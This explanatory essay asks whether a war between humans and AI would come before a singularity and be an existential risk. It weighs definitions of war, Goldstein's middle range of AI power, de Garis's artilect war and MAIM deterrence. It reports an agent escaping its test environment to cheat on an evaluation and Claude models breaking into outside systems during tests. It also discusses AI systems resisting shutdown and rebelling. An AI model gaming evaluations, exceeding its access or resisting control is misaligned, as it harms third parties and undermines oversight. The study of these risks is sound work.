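# War between humans and AI systems: whether it would come before a singularity and whether it is an existential risk

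## The question and its background

A war between humans and AI systems would be large-scale, sustained violence between people and machines, each pursuing their own goals. No such war has happened. Writers who expect one disagree about when it would come, how evenly matched the sides would be and how much humanity could lose. Popular versions tend to combine these questions into a single forecast that AI will soon turn on humans and wipe them out.

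That forecast contains three claims. The first is that the war would come before the "singularity", a period in which AI improves itself or its successors so fast that human affairs change beyond reliable prediction. The second is that the war would be one-sided. The third is that the war is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

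Each claim can be true while the others are false. If thousands of rogue AI agents attacked a country's power grid next year and engineers shut them down after a few bad months, the war would have come early and been one-sided in the humans' favour, but it would not have threatened the species. If a machine far beyond human ability released a pathogen that killed everyone within a week, the result would be one-sided and existential, but the singularity would probably have come first, and many people would hesitate to call it a war. A long, even conflict could end in a truce that leaves humanity poorer but intact, or it could escalate until nobody is left.

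### Why an even contest needs a middle range of power

The claims that war would come before a singularity and that it would be an existential risk are separate, but it is hard to hold both. A war before a singularity would be against weaker AI than a war after one. If the AI is weak enough, people can end the conflict by switching it off. If it is overwhelmingly strong, it may not need to fight a war in the usual military sense.

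The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses this point to define the scope of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He argues that AI systems much weaker than humans might have conflicting goals but would pose little risk. Theories of strategic conflict stop applying to systems dramatically stronger than humans, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. War brings heavy losses to both sides when they are comparable, but the stronger side loses less as the gap widens, until it can take what it wants with almost no losses. Goldstein places a wide "middle" of AI capability between these extremes. A hostile system in this range could carry out cyberattacks, chemical or biological terrorism, or drone attacks, but it would still have to take human retaliation into account.

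Anyone who expects a war that would both come before a singularity and pose an existential risk therefore has to argue that AI could be strong enough to destroy humanity while still far from invincible. Both can be true, since a side can do ruinous damage without being sure of winning.

The middle range is also a range of power, which is different from intelligence. Goldstein's analysis covers a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, and a corporation or government made up of many different AIs. A brilliant system with no factories or weapons may be less dangerous than a million mediocre ones with access to both. So the middle range does not necessarily end when a machine becomes more intelligent than any person.

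### AGI, superintelligence and misaligned goals

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the work humans do, with roughly human-level power to act. Goldstein's definition adds that AGIs have goals that conflict with ours and can reason strategically, which means predicting what others will do and planning around it. This suits his purpose, because only systems like that raise the question of war. But it assumes conflicting goals, and AGI might arrive with goals that people are happy with.

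Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy and technology. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls superintelligence "AI++" and defines it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

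Misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the humans it affects. Mild cases are already familiar. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, points to social media feeds, whose algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Goldstein's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft trained to behave well but that soon produced racist and sexist tweets. To fight a war, an AI system would have to keep a goal over time and plan how to reach it, so neither of these is anything like a combatant.

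Such a system's goals might clash with ours because developers do not write goals into modern AI systems. They train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and it picks up goals indirectly. Sometimes the reward does not match what the developers intended, and the system learns to pursue what was rewarded instead. In other cases, the system learns a goal that fits their intentions throughout training but diverges from them in situations that training did not cover.

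Another, more general reason is what the literature calls instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, it can usually do better with more resources and more freedom of action, and it can do nothing once someone has shut it down. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use more computers. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the dangers of advanced AI, dismissed a "robot rebellion" by resentful machines as science fiction. The more plausible danger, in its view, was that an AI might use the scarce resources humans need to survive for something else. These reasons make a conflict of interests likely, but Goldstein himself stresses that most conflicts never become wars, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.

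People disagree about how often training will go badly wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so the odds are not fixed. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less hopeful about the timing and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence.

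### What "singularity" means

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the same passage but stops just before this condition, which is the part that matters most for the question of war.

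*The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), gave the word "singularity" wide circulation and shifted the emphasis to what people can foresee. Vinge defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would be caused by greater-than-human intelligence, which might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to be sudden, perhaps surprising even the researchers involved, and could offer only analogies for what might follow a month or a day later. If nobody can model the world after the singularity, people can reason in detail only about a war that comes before it, which would bias the debate about timing towards an early war whether or not one is more likely.

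For the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, the singularity is a "future period" of change so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He nonetheless gives it a date, 2045, and gets there by arithmetic on computing power:

- Kurzweil takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to reproduce the working of one brain. Ten billion brains then come to 10²⁶.
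- In the early 2030s, on his estimates, a thousand dollars would buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of a thousand dollars each, or 10²⁶ calculations per second in all: level with humanity.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ by itself. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

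Kurzweil does not foresee separate human and machine camps that could fight a war, because he expects people to merge with their technology until no distinction between human and machine remains. Otherwise, his timetable would seem to leave ample time for an evenly matched war before the singularity. He expects machines to match human computing power in the early 2030s, but he places the singularity more than a decade later because matching humans is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. He also grants that computing power is not the same as ability, so machines that match humans in one may not match them in the other.

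Chalmers sorts these usages into three senses. In the loose sense, "singularity" covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. For example, suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings happen in four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules out the infinity, though it may allow the process to go far past human capacity before it stops. He prefers a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the runaway speed.

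Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to AI+ "soon after", and AI+ to superintelligence "soon after" that. He sets "soon after" at "within decades" to be conservative, finds "within years" reasonable, and notes that some people would say days for the second step. A war between evenly matched sides would have to happen during these intervals, unless superintelligent machines had limited physical power for some time. Decades would leave time for grievances, arms build-ups and failed negotiations, but a few days would hardly leave time for a war to start.

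Chalmers also qualifies each step with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, and one of his examples is a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. A war between humans and AI could do the same, and would then prevent the singularity or delay it for a long time.

### Before a moment, or before a period

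The phrase "before the singularity" is clear enough if the singularity is a single moment, even if nobody knows the date. But if it lasts for years, a war could come before, during or after it, and people may not agree on whether it has begun.

People already disagree about whether the singularity has begun. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version" of self-improvement. By July 2026 he had gone further, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk said much the same that month in response to a post about recent advances in AI. These advances included an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment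 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was unpersuaded because the agent was still trying to complete a task that people had given it and OpenAI could still shut it down. In his view, a real singularity would also involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

Both views settle the question of timing by definition. If Altman is right, no future war can come before the singularity, because the singularity has already begun. On Jackson's test, an AI side able to wage war would need most of the features that mark the singularity's arrival, so a war could hardly come first. Neither result is evidence about the balance of power, which did not change when Altman declared that the singularity had begun. The claim worth testing, in Good's and Chalmers's sense of "singularity", is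 that war would come before AI has improved itself to the point of superintelligence.

### AI in December 2026

AI agents, systems that work through many steps of a task with little supervision, now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI could complete tasks that take a human about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. These times measure how hard a task is for a human expert, mostly in software, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test tasks are no longer adequate for the best systems. AI also does a growing share of AI research. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company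 merged. In one experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the researchers had set out to close. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week, though humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided. The pace has picked up since then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. In November he promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, an offer that Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called "lame". Automation of physical work has moved more slowly. Robots that could mine the minerals, drive the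 trucks and run the factories to build more robots were still a prospect when Altman described them in 2025, and an AI system that went to war today would still depend on chip plants and power stations run by people.

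## What would count as a war between humans and AI

If an AI system killed people by shutting down a country's power grid, whether that was an act of war would depend on the definition of war. The standard definitions are all based on fighting between people. Some are broad enough to include machines, while others exclude them, mostly by accident, because the people who wrote those definitions did not have to consider a nonhuman side.

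### Definitions written for people

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War* (1832), called war "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not mention states, so a machine could be a party to a war. But Clausewitz also described war as a collision of two living forces, and wrote that there would be no war if one side did not resist at all. A strict reader could use the word "living" to exclude AI, but Clausewitz was making a point about resistance.

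The international relations theorist Hedley Bull (1977), in *War and International Order*, was stricter about who can take part in a war. He defined war as "organized violence carried on by political units against each other" (quoted by the website E-IR). A political unit can be a state, a tribe or a faction in a civil war. The killers must be acting for one such unit, and their target must be another. A government that executes criminals or hunts down pirates is not at war with them, because it is using violence against individuals.

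Bull also thought that war depends on shared rules. John Williams, in *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities*, quotes him calling it "unimaginable apart from rules" that tell human beings what behaviour is appropriate. On his account, states have even fought some wars for useful purposes, such as enforcing international law or preserving the balance of power. An AI system that had never accepted any of these rules could still kill a great many people, but it would be hard to call that war in his sense.

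The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which maintains a widely used dataset of armed conflicts, defines a state-based armed conflict as "a contested incompatibility that concerns government and/or territory". Two parties must use armed force over it, at least one of them must be a government, and at least 25 people must die in battle in a calendar year. UCDP classifies the conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year, including civilians killed in crossfire or bombing. "Arms" can be any material means, including sticks, fire and water, so an AI side would easily meet that part of the definition.

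UCDP classifies massacres of civilians as one-sided violence, which it defines as the use of armed force against civilians, by a government or a formally organised group, that kills at least 25 of them in a year. A case cannot be both one-sided violence and armed conflict, whatever its size, and most of the killing in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 counts as one-sided violence. UCDP's general list of definitions also requires the violence to be "deliberate". *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) omits that word but still requires the use of arms "in order to exert violent force". Either version would exclude a machine that killed people by using up resources they needed to live, which the Singularity Institute thought more plausible than a robot rebellion.

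The larger obstacle is that UCDP defines a formally organised group as a group "of people" who have announced a name, so an AI faction would not be a rebel group however many soldiers it killed. AI systems might still qualify in two ways. First, UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, whether or not they have any right to it, so an AI system that seized a capital might count as a government. Second, in conflicts where neither side is a government, UCDP also recognises informal groups without a name and does not specify that their members are people. Taken literally, this second rule means that an AI network could be a party to a conflict with a militia but not with a government's army. Nobody can have intended that, and UCDP would presumably change its definitions quickly if a real case arose.

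International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, treats any resort to armed force between states as an armed conflict, however few people die. For conflicts that involve a non-state party, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set the usual standard in its 1995 *Tadić* decision, which required "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Courts now treat this as a test of organisation and intensity, which riots and isolated attacks do not meet. To judge organisation, they look at whether a group has a command structure and a headquarters, whether it can obtain weapons and plan operations, and whether it can negotiate as a single party. To judge intensity, they look at how often the sides clash and for how long, what weapons they use, and how many people die or flee.

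A swarm of AI agents might coordinate better than any rebel army and yet have no headquarters or spokesman. It could still count as organized, because courts treat these features as evidence of organization and do not require any one of them. Intensity could be harder to show if the AI side fought mainly with software, since lawyers disagree about whether cyber operations that cause no physical damage can ever be intense enough.

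Goldstein avoids most of these difficulties by defining war broadly, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict "fought for the sake of achieving some goal". He does not specify how many people must die, how long the conflict must last or what kinds of combatants must make up each side. This suits an argument about strategy, where incentives matter more than the make-up of the sides. But a war between two human states would also fit, so the definition alone does not distinguish a human–AI war from other wars.

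### Whether AI systems could be a party to a war

One objection to the idea of a war between humans and AI is that wars are fought by organised political bodies, and AI systems have no government. Without one, millions of separate systems might not be able to coordinate well enough to threaten a state. Goldstein has two replies.

First, AI systems could build their own institutions. They would need only enough collective decision-making to gather the power to compete with human states. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers. Next they might pool resources for shared benefits, such as research into making AI more capable, and use online polls to make joint decisions. They could then fund AI police forces to protect them from rogue humans and machines. Once those forces could hold off a small state, the AI systems might tax one another and use cyberattacks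 to punish any that refused to pay. A very large AI corporation could gain similar power if it protected the interests of AI systems and controlled enough resources.

Human groups have done all of these things, but the early steps would be easy to notice and stop. A company whose AI workers went on strike could retrain them or switch to another model. The sequence is more believable if people allow it, either because the AI systems are too useful to give up or because people come to think the systems deserve some rights. Goldstein considers such futures, including one in which governments give AI systems partial legal protection on the way to full legal status, and another in which people set up a democratic AI government to make war less likely.

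Goldstein's second reply is that a war does not need two states. Most wars today are civil wars, and they cause most deaths in war. He thinks the most likely case is that existing states will in effect enslave AI systems, which would give those systems a powerful reason to rebel. Humans and AI would then be like two ethnic groups in the same country. Even poorly coordinated AI systems could wage a guerrilla campaign that disrupted the government, especially where political institutions were already weak. If they won, they could found an AI state, and later wars might be between states.

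This addresses the lack of a state but not the lack of organisation. Guerrillas usually have commanders, a name and demands, and both UCDP and humanitarian law have similar criteria. If a thousand AI systems each sabotaged their owners for unrelated reasons, the sabotage might do enormous damage, but it would be closer to a crime wave than to a civil war.

The lack of an AI government is a fair reason to doubt that a large and varied population of AI systems would go to war together. But it would be little protection against a single powerful system, which needs no one else's agreement, or against thousands of copies of one model, which might make the same choice without any institutions because they are copies.

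### Whether AI could change what war is

All these definitions may be out of date by the time anyone needs them, because machines that think about war for themselves need not think about it as humans do. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, argues that war is a human invention. Chimpanzees attack one another for immediate goals, but they lack the strategies, laws and political systems that make organised violence into war. Until very recently, humans had made every decision in war for more than 40 centuries.

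Zweibelson describes how people might lose their place in the "loop" in which a weapon system gathers information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system takes no important action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, for example by shooting down incoming rockets, while a person watches and can step in. A human behind the loop is too slow to follow what the system is doing. In the most extreme case, all of humanity is under the loop, and a superintelligence makes every important decision for civilisation. Humans might then no longer be able to understand war.

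In 2023, Zweibelson thought AI with general human abilities was decades away, if it was possible at all. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he expects AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade, and he calls the kind of conflict it might bring "phantasmal war", which targets a society's shared sense of reality. A superintelligence could crash financial markets, fill social media with convincing fakes and paralyse infrastructure "without firing a single bullet", and the losers might never realise they had lost. The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which an American system and a Chinese one destroy each other within hours. Neither harms a human directly, but nearly all advanced technology stops working, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century.

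It is not clear that this should be called war. If war is a human construct, something that no human could recognise as war would seem to fall outside it. Zweibelson may have shown instead that AI could replace war with something else. His examples are also less alien than he suggests. States already use cyberattacks and propaganda against each other, and most people do not call that war when there is no violence. He is more convincing that such a conflict would be hard to notice. UCDP's researchers look for stated aims and verified deaths, and an AI side that wanted to win quietly would provide neither.

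Another doubt is whether there would be an opponent at all. If a machine were so far ahead of us that nothing we did could affect its plans, or if it killed people as a side effect of something else, the catastrophe would be like an earthquake or an asteroid strike, which people can prepare for but cannot negotiate with. A weaker AI system with a goal would respond to what we did. Unlike a hurricane, it would look for a way around our defences, and it might hold back if it stood to lose too much by attacking. The two sides would then have something to bargain over, which is why Goldstein can apply a model in which both would rather make a deal than fight.

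### Six cases

The table applies each definition, as written, to six cases. In the second case, the fighting kills thousands of people a year and the AI side has not seized a capital.

| Case | Clausewitz | Bull | UCDP | Humanitarian law | Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suddenly kills everyone and nobody resists | No | No | No, though it resembles one-sided violence | No | No, because it is not sustained |
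| Humans and AI fight for years over power stations and networks | Yes | Only if the AI side is a political unit | No, because the AI side is not a group "of people" | Yes, if the AI side is organised | Yes |
| Humans destroy AI systems that resist by force | Yes | Only if the AI side is a political unit | No, for the same reason | Only if the resistance is organised and prolonged | Only if it is large and sustained |
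| Two states fight with AI weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 1,000 battle deaths in a year | Yes | Yes, if it is large and sustained |
| People lose control to AI peacefully | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI models break into real outside systems during tests in 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

The sudden extermination is not a war under any of the five definitions. A machine whose goal is to eliminate people does not need to force them to submit, and people who die before they know what is happening cannot fight back. If a few armies held out for a year, it would be a war under both Clausewitz's and Goldstein's definitions, even if the machine's goal and the final death toll were exactly the same.

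The long fight over infrastructure is the clearest example of a human–AI war, and UCDP's definition seems to exclude it only by an accident of wording. Even if the definition did not include the word "people", someone would have to decide whether a fight over an electricity grid is about "government and/or territory". It would be strange to decide that it is not, since whoever controls the grid controls much of the state.

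Destroying AI systems that resist is harder to judge, because it depends on what the systems are. If they are only equipment, humans are demolishing their own property, and the only deaths are those the machines cause while resisting. If AI systems have interests of their own, destroying them is closer to killing. UCDP counts deaths but does not specify whether a program can die. On Bull's view, destroying the systems would resemble suppressing pirates unless they had formed a political unit. If the systems could not resist at all, destroying them would not be a war, for the same reason that the sudden extermination of humans was not.

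When two states fight each other with AI weapons, the war is between humans, because the weapons serve the goals of the people who use them. It could become a human–AI war without a pause in the fighting if commanders on both sides could no longer keep up with the AI systems' decisions and the systems began to choose targets for purposes of their own.

A peaceful loss of control involves no violence, so it doesn't meet any of the tests for war, however bad the result. People might hand over one decision after another because AI decided better than they did, then find that they could not take any of them back. Only a concept as broad as "phantasmal war" might cover that.

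In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to this error. It also found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

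That is misaligned behaviour, but it is far from war. There was no armed violence, and each run involved one copy of a model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours on a task that people had given it. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. A system that ignores signs that it has the wrong target can do serious damage without waging war on the people it harms.

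On the narrow definitions, the most one-sided outcomes are not wars, so forecasts of war are a poor guide to danger. Someone who puts the chance of a human–AI war at one percent may expect AI to stay under control, or may expect it to kill everyone before anyone can fight back. These definitions also limit the claim that a human–AI war would be one-sided, because a conflict counts as a war only while the weaker side can still fight.

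## Wars among humans over whether to build advanced AI

People could go to war with each other over AI before any AI system could fight for itself. The best-known forecast of such a war comes from Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who tried to build an artificial brain. He expects humanity to split over whether to create machines far more intelligent than people, and the two sides to fight a war that kills billions. The war would come before the singularity, because one side would be fighting to prevent it. But both sides would be human, so even if de Garis is right, his forecast is not evidence that humans and AI will fight each other.

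### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

In 1989 de Garis argued that the great political question of the next century would be which species should dominate the planet. His magazine article *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine far more intelligent than humans. A second essay he wrote that year, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), foresaw a bitter conflict, on a "planetary and military scale", between people who wanted to build artilects and people who opposed it. The essay considered sending the builders to a distant planet, where they could take the risk alone. De Garis thought some politicians would refuse even that, because the machines could come back.

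In his later work, de Garis describes three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and see this almost as a religion, with humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. Terrans want to forbid it because the machines might wipe people out. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In *The Artilect War* (2001), an early version of his 2005 book, de Garis described himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. He wanted to build such machines and was terrified of what they might do.

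The 2001 version describes how the war might start. Household robots improve every year until their owners become uneasy. Extremists sabotage the companies that make the robots and kill some of their leaders. Then a machine does serious harm, perhaps by poisoning its owners or crashing the stock market, and the United Nations tries to ban any further increase in machine intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry resist at first, but eventually every government adopts Terran policies. The remaining Cosmists escape to the asteroid belt, where a few hundred of them pose as miners while they develop artilects and new weapons. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and eventually one of them attacks.

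De Garis told the story differently in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. In this version, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, but the Cosmists have anticipated the attack and strike back. De Garis had admitted in 2001 that the details were speculation, but he was more confident about the outcome, which in both versions is a major war fought with late 21st-century weapons.

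### The first-strike argument

De Garis thinks the Terrans would have to attack first because waiting would be fatal. His argument has three steps:

1. Artilects might decide to exterminate humanity.
2. Once artilects exist, they would easily win any war against humans.
3. Anyone determined to prevent extermination must therefore attack the people building artilects before they succeed.

To support the first step, de Garis points out that people swat mosquitoes without a thought, though a mosquito is a marvel of engineering, and says an artilect might think as little of us. He also expects engineers to evolve artilects by mutation and selection, which would produce designs too complex for anyone to predict. Such a machine might be hostile, but he never says how likely this is. The Terrans would need to know, because they would be weighing a possible catastrophe against the certain catastrophe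 of war.

The Terrans would also need to know how many people the war would kill. De Garis imagines them killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of other people, which they might find easy to justify. Yet he predicts that the war itself will kill billions. If the Terrans expected this too, a first strike would look much less attractive to them. De Garis acknowledges the irony that humanity, to avoid annihilation by machines, "goes to war against itself and kills itself off (or almost)".

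The claim that artilects would win easily rests on a calculation about hardware. De Garis estimates that a human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and about 10 bits per second per connection. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. He grants that processing speed is not the same as intelligence. Even if it were, the gap would take time to open, and he expects a period in which machines are clever enough to be dangerous but not to escape control. People could still defeat them during that period, so the Terrans would not have to attack before the first dangerous machine appeared.

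This period also leaves time for a war before the singularity. De Garis believed that engineers would have to work out how the brain functions one piece at a time, over many decades, and that machines would improve just as gradually. He called this an assumption, and wrote that if only a few pieces turned out to be necessary, machines could leave human control "in seconds" and the whole debate would become irrelevant. AI developers have since found a route that does not depend on understanding the brain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the dominant method for at least a decade has been to improve performance by using ever more data and computing power. Progress could still slow down, but de Garis's main reason for expecting decades of warning no longer holds.

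The last step of the argument assumes that nothing gentler than an attack would work. De Garis expects a ban to fail, partly because rival states would fear falling behind and partly because people might be able to build artilects in their basements. The fear of falling behind is real, but people cannot yet build the most advanced AI in a basement, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the data centres that house this hardware are so large and hot that developers cannot easily hide them underground. That makes a ban easier to enforce than de Garis supposed.

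An attack would not solve the Terrans' problem either. De Garis expects a new generation of Cosmists to appear after every defeat, and he thinks the wars may repeat "until eventually the Cosmists win", so by his account a first strike would only delay them. It would still be a preventive war, in which one side attacks because it expects to be weaker later, and people have started such wars for reasons no better than this. But de Garis's argument does not support his claim that the Terrans would be forced to fight.

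### The prediction of billions of deaths

De Garis extrapolates his death toll, which he calls "gigadeath", from the death tolls of three earlier wars. The table lists his figures beside rough estimates of world population.

| War | Deaths (de Garis) | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, to 1815 | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| First World War, to 1918 | 20 million | 1.8 billion | 1.1% |
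| Second World War, to 1945 | 50–100 million | 2.3 billion | 2–4% |

The result depends on whether the death toll of major wars grows exponentially or linearly. It grew by a factor of 50 to 100 between 1815 and 1945. If it kept multiplying at that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people. If it instead rose by a constant amount each year, such a war would kill only about 105 to 210 million. Three data points cannot show which trend is right, and de Garis gives no reason to prefer the exponential one.

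They are also a strange choice of points. Historians estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. If the steep line starts from 4 million, it reaches between 0.8 and 3.6 billion in 2090, so this correction alone brings the lower estimate below a billion. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. Including it would put a war as deadly as the First World War on the graph half a century too early to fit the line.

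Population growth explains only a small part of the increase, since the number of people little more than doubled between 1815 and 1945. If the *share* of humanity killed had kept rising at the same rate, a war in 2090 would kill about two-thirds of all people on the low estimate and nearly three times as many people as exist on the high one. The increase must therefore slow at some point, but we cannot predict that point from past wars.

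The steep rise in deaths from major wars may already have slowed. The trend implies that a major war today would kill more than half a billion people, but no war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War. De Garis could reply that he is predicting how deadly a major war would be, not how often one happens. Researchers disagree about whether great wars have become less likely, because such wars are so rare and vary so much in size that eighty years without one could be luck.

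More advanced weapons do not have to kill more people, either. In his magazine column *May the Smartest Machine Win* (1993), Kurzweil imagined two societies letting their machines fight somewhere remote, such as outer space, after which the side that had lost its defences would have to submit. He thought there might be few casualties, especially among civilians, but that this was not guaranteed, since some strategists would still want to hold whole populations hostage. He also estimated that the world's arsenals had more than a million times the destructive power of the atomic bombs of 1945. That is a much better reason than the graph to believe that a war could kill billions, but it applies to any war between nuclear powers, whether or not they are fighting over AI.

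### Would people take sides?

De Garis often ends his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the vote usually falls between 60/40 and 40/60. He concludes that such an even split will make the war more bitter.

These votes are weak evidence. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about artilects and had just listened to a man who longs to build them, and saying yes had no consequences for them. The question also groups people who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction with people who would accept even odds, and it does not cover whether they would kill for their opinion. De Garis did not rely on the votes in 2001. He guessed that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is such a powerful emotion. If so, the likely result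 is a popular ban and a small underground movement, which is what his own story describes until the Cosmists acquire weapons that can threaten the whole earth.

De Garis and Kurzweil have discussed the rise of artilects in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, with Kurzweil as the optimist. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology, but in his 2001 draft de Garis called it naïve to think they could avoid the war by becoming cyborgs. That would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, which he thought they obviously would not. He calculated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. A mother who put such a grain into her baby's brain would, in his view, have replaced the baby with an "artilect in human disguise". Whether a cyborg was still human would give people one more thing to fight about, and Terrans would become more paranoid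 if they could not tell cyborgs from other people.

De Garis is right that a merger would not happen evenly. But uneven change leads to war only if the people left behind are willing and able to attack, and many of them might prefer to catch up. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was also unconvinced by the forecast. In his admiring profile *Hugo de Garis*, he doubted that there would be another world war, and suspected that any such war would be about religion, money and national pride. He did expect a long argument over AI, mixed up with these older quarrels.

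### Threats between states

The best-known modern theory of attacks on AI projects centres on national rivalry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Unlike de Garis's Terrans, who object to the machines whoever builds them, a state in this theory might be happy to build a superintelligence itself, but it fears what a rival would do with one, or that the rival would lose control of it.

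In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney set out the reasoning, assuming the United States is ahead in AI. Superintelligence would let the Americans dominate the world. China would rather risk a war than accept that, so it threatens to attack American AI projects. The Americans would rather slow down than fight, and both countries hold back.

The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A state that detected one in a rival country would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Meanwhile, states would discuss what they found unacceptable, open their projects to inspection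 and avoid protecting them so heavily that others saw it as a provocation.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI research advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Refining MAIM*, adds that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to tell when to carry it out. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the theory assumes.

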